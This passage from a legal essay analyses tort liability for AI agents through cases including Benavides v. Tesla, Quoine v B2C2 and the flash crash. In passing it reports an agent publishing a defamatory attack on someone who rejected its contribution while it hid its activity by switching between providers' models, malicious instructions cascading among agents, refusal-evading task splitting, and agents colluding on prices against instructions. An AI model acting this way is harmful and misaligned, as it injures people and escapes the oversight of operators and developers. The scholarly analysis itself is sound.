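The contractor rule gives users a reason to supervise less. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt warns that a "naïve application of agency law", the law on people who act on behalf of others, could make it harder to hold anyone responsible for an AI agent. He quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who points out that the more autonomous an agent is, the less likely its principal, the person it acts for, is to be liable. Operators could therefore avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate", and under a simple contractor rule their best defence would be that they had told the agent "you respond, dont ask me".

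Yao does not go that far, and would make the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether there were warning signs. This is sensible, but it is ordinary negligence. Giving up control may be what makes the user negligent, even though it helps the user under the contractor rule.

The law can excuse a homeowner because the injured passer-by can still sue the roofer, who is a legal person and often has insurance. An agent is not a legal person and has no insurance, so the analogy works only if there is a company to sue in its place. Heyneman used a commercial service, Shortwave, which can reasonably be compared with a contractor. The agent that attacked Shambaugh ran on free software, on a virtual machine that its operator controlled, and switched between models from several companies so that none of them saw everything it did. None of those companies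 looks much like a roofer. The operator is the obvious defendant, and a rule that excused the operator might leave Shambaugh with nobody to sue.

The frolic rule has a similar problem. When a driver takes the employer's van to the beach, the employer isn't liable, but the victim can still sue the driver. An AI agent can't be held liable, so its victim has no such claim. Yao fills the gap with strict product liability, but that normally covers only physical injury and property damage from a commercial seller's product. A plaintiff like Shambaugh, whose reputation was damaged by a free program, would probably fail.

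Yao's main example of drift, *Garcia*, raises a different difficulty. The user was the boy who died, and nobody was trying to hold him liable for what the chatbot did, so releasing him from vicarious liability doesn't affect the outcome. Liability depends entirely on the claim that the product was defective, which his mother could make without any theory of frolics.

### Treating the agent as an employee

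Lior rejects the idea that an AI agent can go on a frolic. She argues that an employee has a life outside work, but an AI agent exists only to carry out the tasks people give it, so its principal is responsible for everything it does, even when it is misaligned. Her premise that developers code an agent's purposes into it in advance fits a fixed program better than an agent that rewrites its own soul document, but her conclusion doesn't depend on it. An employee on a frolic is pursuing private business and can pay for the harm it causes, whereas an agent that goes wrong has no private business and no money, so the law has nobody else to transfer responsibility to.

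Lior defines the principal as whoever was best able to influence the agent through monitoring, supervision and guidance, which is not always the user. Early in an agent's development this will often be the developer, but she expects it to be the operator or owner more often as agents become common. Shambaugh's attacker would almost certainly be the principal, having chosen the agent's tasks, personality and level of supervision. In the Davos case, the principal could be Shortwave, which could have required approval for promises of money, or Heyneman, who wrote the instructions, or both. The drawback is that the parties may not know until after a trial who the principal was, and therefore who should have bought insurance.

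In a 2024 essay quoted by Kolt, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that "people should not be able to obtain a reduced duty of care" by using an AI agent in place of a human one. They also argue that courts can impose liability without finding out what an AI intended, by attributing intentions to it and applying objective standards to its behaviour. The comparison with a human agent works well for the Shambaugh case. If the operator had employed a person to run the blog and told that person not to ask before posting, the operator would probably be liable for a defamatory post about a rejected contribution, and replacing the person with software should not change that.

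But the result of the comparison depends on which human we imagine. If the operator had commissioned the same post from a freelance writer with complete freedom, the contractor rule might protect the operator. The question is then whether an agent is more like an employee or a freelancer, which is where Yao began. An agent is usually more like an employee, because the user can give it new instructions at any time, limit what it can access, and switch it off. The operator in Shambaugh's case rarely used that control, but employers are also liable for employees they fail to supervise.

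For now, courts would have to extend existing law to adopt any of these views. Kolt notes that the American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents, though it qualifies this with "at present". He therefore uses agency law only as a guide to the problems.

Two of its rules still seem useful to Kolt. A principal is liable for wrongs that are within the agent's actual authority, or that the principal later *ratifies* (accepts as its own). A principal is also liable for its own negligence in choosing, training, supervising or keeping an agent. In Shambaugh's case, the operator left the agent running for six days, which is some evidence of both ratification and negligence, though telling it to be more professional is evidence against ratification. To divide liability among developers, deployers and users,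 Kolt would ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it. The first test is close to Lior's, and the second would expose large companies to liability even when they had done little wrong.

### How vicarious liability changes the causal question

In a negligence claim against the operator, Shambaugh would have to identify something careless that the operator did, such as letting the agent publish without review. He would then have to prove that a review would have stopped the post, which is doubtful if the operator liked combative agents. He would not have to prove either point in a vicarious liability claim. He would instead need to show that the post harmed him, that a person who published it would have committed a wrong, and that publishing it was part of the agent's job.

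The agent's act also could not be a superseding cause, because the law would treat it as the operator's own. California already bars the argument that an AI acted autonomously. A court would ask whether the act was within the scope of the agent's work, much as it does for employees, and the operator would not need to have foreseen anything. Proximate cause would still limit liability for what happened *after* the act, so the operator would have a good defence over Ars Technica's invented quotations.

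In the hospital example, a negligence claim requires the family to prove that firm B should have built in a check of weight against age. Under vicarious liability, they would ask what a competent person would have done in the agent's place. If B's agent received the child's age, a careful person would have noticed that the weight did not fit it and queried the order. B would be liable even if no reasonable test could have revealed that its agent would miss this. The but-for test would compare what the agent did with what a careful person would have done, and B's development process would no longer matter.

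Vicarious liability is narrower than strict liability, though this makes them look similar. If B's agent received only the weight, had no reason to doubt it and no way to ask for more, a careful person would have made the same calculation, so there would be no wrong for which B could be vicariously liable. The family would still have to base its claim on firm C's connector, which is not an agent and has no human equivalent.

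Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, would abandon much of this inquiry. They argue that human and machine contributions can become impossible to separate, and that businesses should instead be liable under strict or no-fault schemes, some of them industry-specific. The soul document supports their argument, since even the operator could not tell who had written some of its lines. But at Davos it was fairly clear who had added the sponsorship, and a scheme built around businesses would not obviously cover an anonymous hobbyist. Vicarious liability depends less on separating the contributions, because the operator would be liable whether the operator or the agent had written "Don't stand down".

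The contractor rule works better further along a pipeline, when firm A's agent delegates a task to firm B's agent. B can be sued and can buy insurance, so it makes sense for B to be vicariously liable for its own agent and for A to be liable only for its own mistakes, such as careless selection. That division fails if A's agent picks a supplier that is anonymous or has no money. A court could then treat the choice itself as negligent, since a careful person hiring for a hospital would have checked who was behind the service.

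## Benavides v. Tesla and the division of fault

Heyneman was asleep when his agent promised the money, and Shambaugh's attacker had told the agent not to ask. Many other systems do keep a person in charge of catching the software's mistakes, but the person does it badly. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the leading American example, a driver looked away while his car steered itself, and a jury decided that he and Tesla had both caused a death. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was much simpler in 2019 than today's AI agents, but it also acted on its own while a person had to supervise it.

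### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts, most of which the parties agreed on. Autopilot combined cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. On this type of road, the cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62, which suspended the limit, but Autosteer kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

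The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm about them. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

"Oh my God, I wasn't looking," McGee told the emergency operator. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

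It is less clear how much the car warned him. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) counted one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds before impact. According to the court's order, a message that the cruise control would not brake appeared 66 seconds before impact, and no other alert followed until Autopilot shut itself off in the last two seconds.

### Two accounts of the cause

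Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, and the case went to trial only on strict liability. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that Autopilot had three design defects. First, they said, Tesla let drivers use Autosteer on other roads even though Tesla's manual restricted it to highways and limited-access roads. Second, Autopilot checked drivers' attention through the steering wheel rather than with a camera. Third, the car did not brake for hazards it had detected.

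Each defect needs its own but-for argument. The braking argument is mostly about engineering. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore testified that if the car had braked or sounded an alarm when it detected the obstacles, the crash would have been avoidable or at least much slower. Tesla replied that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it. Tesla's expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from that year, though with their driver-assistance systems switched off. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and another car may then rear-end it.

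The effect of the other two defects is harder to judge because it depends on what McGee would have done in a different car. If Autosteer had refused to work on Card Sound Road, the car might have started to drift when he reached down, and he might have left the phone on the floor. But drivers without Autopilot also drop their phones, and some run that same stop sign. Both of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted anyway. One of them, Mary Cummings, thought Autopilot had made him complacent but agreed it would be speculative to say he would not have used his phone without it.

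Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, and the car detected his hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds. He had driven the road dozens of times and knew the car stopped at that sign only when he braked.

### Why McGee was not the sole cause

Judge Beth Bloom refused in June 2025 to end the case before trial. Under Florida law, a harm can have several proximate causes, and a defendant's conduct need not be the main one. Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had led drivers, "and McGee in particular", to rely on it too much. She accepted that no redesign could guarantee he would have left his phone alone. But the plaintiffs only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in causing the harm, and at that stage she had to draw reasonable inferences in their favour.

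Moore had also agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. This concession is less damaging than it sounds, because it would be true of almost any driver and carmaker. Tesla had made its choices about roads and monitoring long before, and the law does not put all the responsibility on the last person who could have prevented an accident.

McGee's carelessness was not a superseding cause either, for the reason the Restatement gives in section 34. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. If that was the defect, driver inattention was the danger it created, and Tesla could not treat McGee's inattention as an independent event.

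Tesla's strongest precedents were Florida cases about people who had misused a product. In one, *Grieco v. Daiho Sangyo*, a driver had inhaled a cleaning spray to get high before a crash. McGee was using Autopilot to help him drive, which is what Tesla sells it for, and a driver's misplaced trust is a much more ordinary consequence of selling Autopilot than inhalation is of selling cleaning spray. Tesla has a better argument about McGee's speed, because he deliberately overrode part of the system and had received a message about how this affected braking.

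The strongest evidence that McGee's inattention was foreseeable came from his own car. When a driver ignored too many warnings, Autopilot disabled Autosteer for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in about three months, and he had learned that he could restore Autopilot by pulling over and putting the car in park. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Moore suggested locking drivers out of Autosteer for a week after three strikeouts, which would have kept McGee from using it for much of the time he owned the car.

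The National Transportation Safety Board had also warned Tesla. After investigating an earlier fatal crash, it recommended in 2017 that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla did not respond. The plaintiffs pointed out that Cadillac was already restricting its system to suitable roads. Midpage, a legal research service, reports that Bloom also allowed evidence of three earlier Tesla accidents on the issues of the design and what Tesla knew.

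Other evidence was weaker. The federal road safety regulator later found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, which led to a recall in 2023. That finding is better evidence about the design than about what Tesla knew in 2019. The plaintiffs also relied heavily on Elon Musk's claims about Autopilot, but there was no evidence that McGee had heard them. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself.

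McGee's testimony helped both sides. He knew that he was responsible for the car and that it would not stop at stop signs. But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and believed it would not hit a parked car. So he could understand his duty and still take a risk he would not otherwise have taken.

### How 33 percent became $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides Leon's death. The Express Tribune (2025) notes that McGee was not a defendant and would not pay his share. He had settled with the plaintiffs earlier, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The jury could still assign him fault because Florida lets juries assign fault to people who are not parties to the case.

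Florida abolished joint and several liability for most accident claims in 2006. Tesla therefore owed 33 percent of $129 million, or about $42.6 million. The other $86.4 million was McGee's share, of which the plaintiffs will receive only what he paid in the settlement. Under full joint and several liability, they could have collected McGee's share from Tesla as well, less a credit for the settlement.

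McGee himself would recover nothing from Tesla under Florida's current rule, because he was more than half at fault. The victims had done nothing wrong, so his share of the fault reduced what they could collect from Tesla but did not bar their claim. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes *Benavides* as the first Autopilot case of its kind with a third party as the victim. In an earlier trial over a fatal crash, the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla.

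The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Juries do not divide punitive damages by fault, so the driver's 67 percent share of the fault did not reduce this award, which made up more than four-fifths of Tesla's total of about $243 million. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

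Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing among other things that McGee's share should have been "much closer to 100% than 67%". Bloom refused in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Part of the dispute over punitive damages depends on how fault was divided. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory award. If the court multiplies the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million, and the punitive award falls below it. Tesla wants the court to multiply only the $42.6 million that Tesla owes, which would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million. It also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to $42.6 million. Under either argument, a defendant with a small share of the fault would pay less in both compensatory and punitive damages.

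The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, goes further in a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that punitive damages should be unavailable when someone else was mainly at fault. But a company can show extreme disregard for a danger even if another person contributed more to the accident. The foundation's other arguments seem stronger. They are that Tesla followed the industry's standards and took some steps against misuse, and that a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages in a similar Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, in 2025. The Eleventh Circuit could remove the punitive award without disturbing the jury's finding on causation.

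### Careless approval in a pipeline

In the hospital example, a pharmacist who approves the overdose without reading a clear screen is in much the same position as McGee. Firm A will argue that the pharmacist was the last person who could have prevented the overdose and so was its only cause. This argument should usually fail, as it did for Tesla. A firm that sends a pharmacist hundreds of orders a day should expect the pharmacist to approve some of them hastily, and the risk of a wrong dose being approved that way is a good reason to set a limit on children's doses. The pharmacist's carelessness makes the hospital liable along with the others.

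The approval log could help the child's family as the 23 strikeouts helped the plaintiffs against Tesla. Suppose it shows that pharmacists approve 98 percent of orders within three seconds. If A could see those figures, it knew that pharmacist approval was barely a check, and it could hardly argue that the fatal approval was unforeseeable. The figures would also be evidence against the hospital, which could have hired more pharmacists or slowed the queue.

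If a pharmacist saw that the dose was wrong and approved it in order to harm the child, that approval would probably be a superseding cause, because few firms design a dosing system to guard against deliberate harm by a pharmacist. A firm also isn't liable merely because the reviewer was careless. If A's agent had flagged the weight in red and refused to continue until someone confirmed it, A might have done all that a careful firm would do, and the hospital could bear all the fault.

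McGee's 67 percent is also a poor guide to a reviewer's usual share of fault, because he was speeding at night and groping for a phone. A pharmacist who misses one number near the end of a long shift is much less blameworthy, and a jury could reasonably assign a far smaller percentage.

*Benavides* offers even less guidance on the other parts of a pipeline. Tesla made the car, the steering software and the warnings, and it held the record of the strikeouts. So the jury never had to divide the 33 percent among several software firms, or decide whether one program's mistake excused the firm whose program relied on it. Nor did it have to say which of the alleged defects had caused the crash. In the overdose case, firms A, B and C would each blame the other two as well as the pharmacist. The firm that knew about the hasty approvals might have had no control over the connector that supplied the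 wrong weight.

### Selbst on the limits of human users

The law professor Andrew Selbst doubts that negligence law can adequately handle cases involving people in the pharmacist's position. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), he observes that lawyers had concentrated on robots that replace people, although most AI at the time helped people make decisions. When such a decision hurts someone, liability for negligence depends on whether the user was careless. Selbst thinks AI makes that hard to judge well.

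Users often cannot predict when an AI system will be wrong or tell from its output that it is. AI is useful partly because it finds patterns that people miss, so a doctor who overrides every surprising recommendation might as well not use it. People are also bad at monitoring a system that is nearly always right and taking over instantly when it fails. Selbst's examples include drivers of partly automated cars. AI also adds new security weaknesses to decisions that used to involve no software, and its errors can harm some groups more than others even when each decision looks reasonable.

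If no reasonable pharmacist would have caught the error, the injured child has no claim based on the approval. Selbst concludes that compensating people regardless of individual fault is likely to work better than trying to repair negligence law.

One reply, which answers much of Selbst's argument about attention, is that a company can be at fault for selling a product that relies on users to do what they can't. Tesla's customers could not watch the road perfectly for hours while the car steered, and the plaintiffs argued that Tesla was at fault for building a system that depended on their attention. The child's family could make the same argument. If nobody can check 400 orders a shift properly, the hospital was careless to rely on the check, and firm A may have been careless to sell a product that needed it.

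It is a weaker answer to Selbst's argument about unpredictable errors. Herbosch would say that a user can at least foresee the kind of error an AI tool makes and decide whether relying on it is reasonable. That reply works when relying on the tool was a bad decision. But if the tool was better than any doctor, the hospital was right to use it, and its makers had tested it carefully, then nobody was at fault when it made a mistake. Selbst's case for compensation without fault is strongest in such cases.

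The verdict also suggests that jurors may be too ready to blame the person, a danger opposite to the one that worries Selbst. The jury heard at length how automation makes people complacent, and it still put two-thirds of the fault on the human. McGee's driving was bad enough to explain that. But jurors all know what driving is like and few know how to design a car, so they may find it easier to blame the person than the system. Where several liability applies, shifting fault to the person reduces what the victim recovers if that person cannot pay.

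### The overdose when one firm can't pay

Suppose a jury values the child's injury at $1,000,000. It assigns 30 percent of the fault to the hospital (for the pharmacist's approval), 35 percent to firm A, 20 percent to firm B and 15 percent to firm C. Firm A is insolvent and has no insurance.

Under several liability, the hospital pays $300,000, B pays $200,000 and C pays $150,000. The family collects $650,000 and loses A's $350,000.

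Under joint and several liability, the family collects the full $1,000,000. If it collects everything from the hospital, the hospital can recover $200,000 from B and $150,000 from C. If contribution is limited to each firm's own percentage, the hospital is left paying $650,000. If the family chooses C instead, C can recover $300,000 from the hospital and $200,000 from B, so it ends up paying $500,000 for 15 percent of the fault. (EU product liability law also starts from joint liability.)

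Some states avoid that result by dividing an insolvent defendant's share among the solvent defendants in proportion to their fault. The three solvent defendants bear 65 percent of the fault, so once A's share is divided, the hospital's share rises to 30/65, or about 46 percent, B's to about 31 percent, and C's to about 23 percent. The family still recovers its full damages.

| | Fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability, if the family collects from the hospital | Pays after reallocation |
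|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 30% | $300,000 | $650,000 | $461,538 |
| Firm A (insolvent) | 35% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Firm B | 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $307,692 |
| Firm C | 15% | $150,000 | $150,000 | $230,769 |
| **Family receives** | | **$650,000** | **$1,000,000** | **$1,000,000** (rounded) |

The rule also affects what the parties will argue at trial. Suppose B persuades the jury to move 10 points of its fault to A, the insolvent firm. Under several liability, B saves $100,000 and the family loses the same amount. The family therefore has to argue that A was hardly to blame, even if A was the worst offender, much as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* had every reason to play down the driver's fault. Under reallocation, the family loses nothing because the hospital and C make up the difference, so those two have a reason to contest B's account.

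## Harm from programs that interact when none is defective

In the overdose case, the jury could divide the fault because each firm had done something careless. But programs can also cause harm together when each one works as its owner intended. It is then usually hard to identify a wrongful act, even though the causes are easy to find.

### Two booksellers and a book about flies

In April 2011 two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were asking millions of dollars for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book by Peter Lawrence. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices and explained them in a blog post, which the AI Incident Database reprints as *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Adweek quotes his finding that once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

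If bordeebook starts at price *P*, profnath sets its price at 0.9983*P*, and bordeebook then raises its own to 1.270589 × 0.9983*P*, or about 1.268*P*. Each cycle raises the price by about 27 percent. At one cycle a day, a $100 book costs more than $1,000 after ten days and about $23 million after 52.

The price kept rising only because each seller's rule responded to the other's price and the two multipliers had a product greater than 1. If the other seller's price had stayed at $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06, and neither would have changed its price again. According to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, bordeebook's price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. Someone at profnath then noticed and cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program lowered its own to $134.97 in response.

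Nobody was hurt, but the same loop could injure a patient. Suppose a hospital uses two agents from different firms. One raises the dose of a sedative until the patient is calm, and the other raises the dose of a stimulant until the patient is alert. Each firm tested its agent alone, and the dose always settled at a safe level. When the two agents run together, each counteracts the other, and both doses climb until the patient's heart fails.

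Both agents are but-for causes, because the doses would have settled if either had been absent. The family will find it harder to prove that anyone was careless. Eisen noted that neither bookseller's program had a sanity check on its prices, and the family could make the same complaint about the missing limits on the doses. A limit on either drug would have stopped the doses from climbing, so each missing limit is also a but-for cause. Causation is therefore easier to prove here than in the case of the missed allergy warning, where correcting only one failure would have changed nothing.

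Cases in which no one is at fault are rarer than they seem, because a dose limit is easy to add and a firm that sells to hospitals should expect other machines to be treating the same patient. The family loses only if a careful firm would have left the limit out or set it too high to help.

### Quoine v B2C2

In Singapore, a similar runaway price led to a lawsuit. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98 percent of the market-making on it, posting offers so that others always had someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped posting offers to trade ether and bitcoin for each other, and over the next six days the existing offers ran out.

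On 19 April, using the few offers left, the platform's software calculated that two traders could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2, another market maker, had programmed its software to ask for 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate of about 0.04, if it found too few offers to work from. Thirteen trades went through at about that price, and the two traders were charged about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.

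Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. A majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected that defence in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Because software has no knowledge, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew between writing the program and the trades. He had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin mainly to keep the software running and to protect his firm, not to exploit anyone's error. To know of the buyers' mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

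One judge dissented and would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have seen the trades as anything but a gross error. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's technology and media regulator, quotes his test.

*Quoine* concerns contract and mistake, so it does not decide when a firm is liable in negligence. It is still useful as a warning against concluding too quickly that nobody was at fault. Every trading program did what its programmer had told it to do, but the chain began when someone at Quoine forgot to make an update. If the two buyers had sued in tort, they would have started with that oversight. (They would also have had to deal with the purely financial nature of their loss and with Quoine's terms, which disclaimed responsibility for it.)

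Negligence law should also adopt the majority's treatment of time. Even if a programmer expected no trouble when writing the code, the majority would count what the programmer learned later if the programmer then let the software run. Similarly, a firm that could not have predicted a price loop or a climbing dose is in a much worse legal position once it has seen one and left its agent on.

The phrase about a perfect storm fits negligence less well. The majority said that the programmer need only know of the *type* of mistake, not its details, which resembles the rule in *Hughes* about the lamp and the manhole. Boonen knew that the offers might run out and that his extreme price would then take effect. A jury in a negligence case could find that knowledge sufficient, even if he had never imagined the password change or the forced purchases.

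The court also limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. An AI agent might quote a price that no programmer chose. IMDA treats it as an open question whether the test extends to such agents, and warns that their owners might escape responsibility because the agents behaved unexpectedly. Negligence suits this problem better because it does not require proof of what anyone actually knew.

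### The flash crash and its disputed causes

Lawyers could reconstruct the chain of events in *Quoine*, but experts still disagree about what caused the crash of 6 May 2010, when thousands of people and programs were trading. The Dow Jones share index fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of the loss in the next fifteen. Shares in Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent, then recovered.

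In September 2010, staff of the US regulators SEC and CFTC published a joint report that emphasized one very large sale. According to the extract in TraderPlanet, a mutual fund group had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace equal to 9 percent of trading volume. When trading volume rose, the program sold faster (CNNMoney, 2010). Buyers then disappeared, first from the futures market and later from individual shares.

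But in a speech that October, the SEC pointed out that half of the contracts were sold after 2:45 p.m., when the market was already recovering, so the pattern of prices and volumes did not by itself show that the sale had played a leading role. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides based on trading records, also clears the high-frequency traders whom many people had blamed, because they behaved as they had on the three previous days.

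In 2015 the US government also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the 2010 flash crash. He had been trying to move the price by placing orders he intended to cancel, which is called spoofing. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his main program's orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all the sell orders in the market before he cancelled them, a minute or two before the plunge. He admitted contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention.

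Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin doubt that Sarao was even a but-for cause in *The Flash Crash* (2016). They examined every order in the futures market to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They also argue that nobody could have foreseen a crash from his trading. They favour the regulators' first explanation, a large sale when traders were already nervous. But they cannot rule out that some trading program detected and reacted to signals like Sarao's, because the owners of these programs have not published how the programs worked.

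Sarao's admission does not settle whether he would have been liable for losses in the crash. Spoofing is illegal whether or not it causes a crash, so the government could punish him without proving what the market would have done without him. A shareholder suing him over the crash would have had to prove that, and nobody can rerun the afternoon to find out. Even in a market so unstable that any one of a million orders could set off a crash, most of those orders would be proper, and the traders who placed them would not be liable.

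Language models could make such crashes deeper. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a simulation in which 400 trading agents turned a 9.2 percent fall, about the size of the one in 2010, into a 17.3 percent fall. No attacker was involved and nobody had tampered with the agents, but some of them ran on models that tend to sell when prices fall. Removing any one agent would presumably have changed very little, so each owner, considered separately, could avoid liability under the but-for test even though the agents together almost doubled the fall.

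### Whether a cascade can have no proximate cause

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) claims that when the compromise of one agent spreads through a network of well-behaved agents, the resulting failures "have no proximate cause in the sense tort law requires".

That is wrong about the example, because a compromise usually begins with someone's wrongful act. An attacker took over the first agent, and its owner may have been careless in leaving it exposed. If poor security is dangerous because an intruder's instructions will spread, their spread is within the risk that the carelessness created, and the owner can be liable for it. The well-behaved agents that pass the instructions on do not break the chain of causation, just as the two men who threw on the lit firework in *Scott v. Shepherd* did not.

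An experiment described by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues shows that even the but-for test can work in a cascade. In a simulated chemical laboratory run by seven agents, one compromised agent spread malicious instructions to the others. With no defence, 23.3 percent of the runs ended in an explosion. When the researchers gave the agents false memories of refusing such instructions and warning the other agents, the figure fell to 10 percent.

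Suppose a real laboratory carelessly left out this defence and an explosion injured its workers. If the defence prevents some explosions and never causes any, it would have prevented 13.3 of every 23.3, or about 57 percent, so the workers could show that it would more likely than not have saved them. A weaker version of the defence, in which the agents remembered refusing but did not remember warning anyone, reduced the rate only to 16.7 percent. That version would have prevented about 28 percent of the explosions, so workers who could complain only that it was missing would lose.

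The claim that a cascade has no proximate cause is more persuasive when the cascade starts without a wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, distinguishes cascades of error from cascades in which malicious instructions copy themselves from agent to agent. In a cascade of error, one agent makes a mistake, the next accepts it as valid, and the consequences grow at each step. An honest mistake may involve no carelessness, and then there is no wrong for proximate cause to connect to the harm. But it is more accurate to say that such a cascade has no wrongdoer than that it has no proximate cause.

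Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also cite attacks in which a criminal gives the difficult but innocent parts of a job to a strong model and the harmful parts to a weaker model that refuses less often. Each model may work within its specification, which makes a product liability claim difficult. The harm still has a legal cause, because the criminal intended it.

Price-fixing is a harder case. In one set of simulations, agents told not to collude still arrived at collusive prices, and the written prohibition made no measurable difference. Penalties that the system enforced automatically reduced the collusion. A firm that knew of such results and still relied on a written instruction would look careless, even though its agent had no identifiable defect.

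### Overlapping causes and the NESS test

Each program was necessary for the harm in both the booksellers' case and the case of the two hospital agents, so a court would not need section 27 of the Restatement, which covers causes that were each enough alone, such as two fires.

The case is harder when each program is neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. Suppose seven firms each run an agent that sends 100 requests a second to the server that carries a hospital's alarms. The server fails at 500 requests a second, an alarm doesn't sound, and a patient is injured. If any one firm had sent nothing, the server would still have received 600 requests a second and failed, so no firm is a but-for cause. No firm was sufficient alone either, because 100 requests a second would not have crashed the server.

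The NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from the work of Hart and Honoré, deals with this problem by treating something as a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions that actually existed. Any five of the firms were enough to crash the server, but four were not, so each of the seven was a necessary element of a sufficient set and is therefore a cause. A comment to section 27 reaches the same result for three people who carelessly lean on a car at the edge of a cliff, when any two of them would have pushed it over.

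The test needs a good account of what would have been enough to cause the harm. An engineer can measure the server's limit, but nobody knows what combination of orders was enough to start the flash crash, so the test can't show whether Sarao's orders were part of one. AI agents make this harder because many respond differently to the same input. If an agent sells in only three out of ten identical situations, no set of conditions guarantees that it will sell, and a court would have to settle for conditions that made the sale likely.

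NESS also does not determine fault or each party's share of responsibility. It only identifies causes, although *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes it as dividing all the responsibility for a harm among individuals. If 100 requests a second is a normal load and no firm had reason to know about the other six, perhaps none of the seven is liable, even though all are causes. The hospital, which let all seven connect, may be the better defendant.

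### Summers, Sindell and the unidentified cause

Two California cases help plaintiffs who can prove that someone wronged them but not who did the damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The pellet came from one of their guns, but he couldn't prove which. Under the ordinary burden of proof he would have lost to both, because each was only 50 percent likely to have fired it. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his, and held both liable when neither could. Lawyers call this alternative liability.

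The rule would suit a hospital whose two suppliers both carelessly let their agents accept unsigned messages, if one of the agents passed on a forged dose and the record of which one is gone. The plaintiff must normally sue everyone who might have done it and prove that each of them was careless. In a long chain, some firms will have been careful and another may be anonymous, so the rule often fails just where the uncertainty is greatest. It also does not fit the booksellers or the two hospital agents. There is no mystery about which program did the damage, because both did, and the plaintiff still has to prove that each owner was careless. (Liability for acting in concert does not help either, since the programs had no common plan.)

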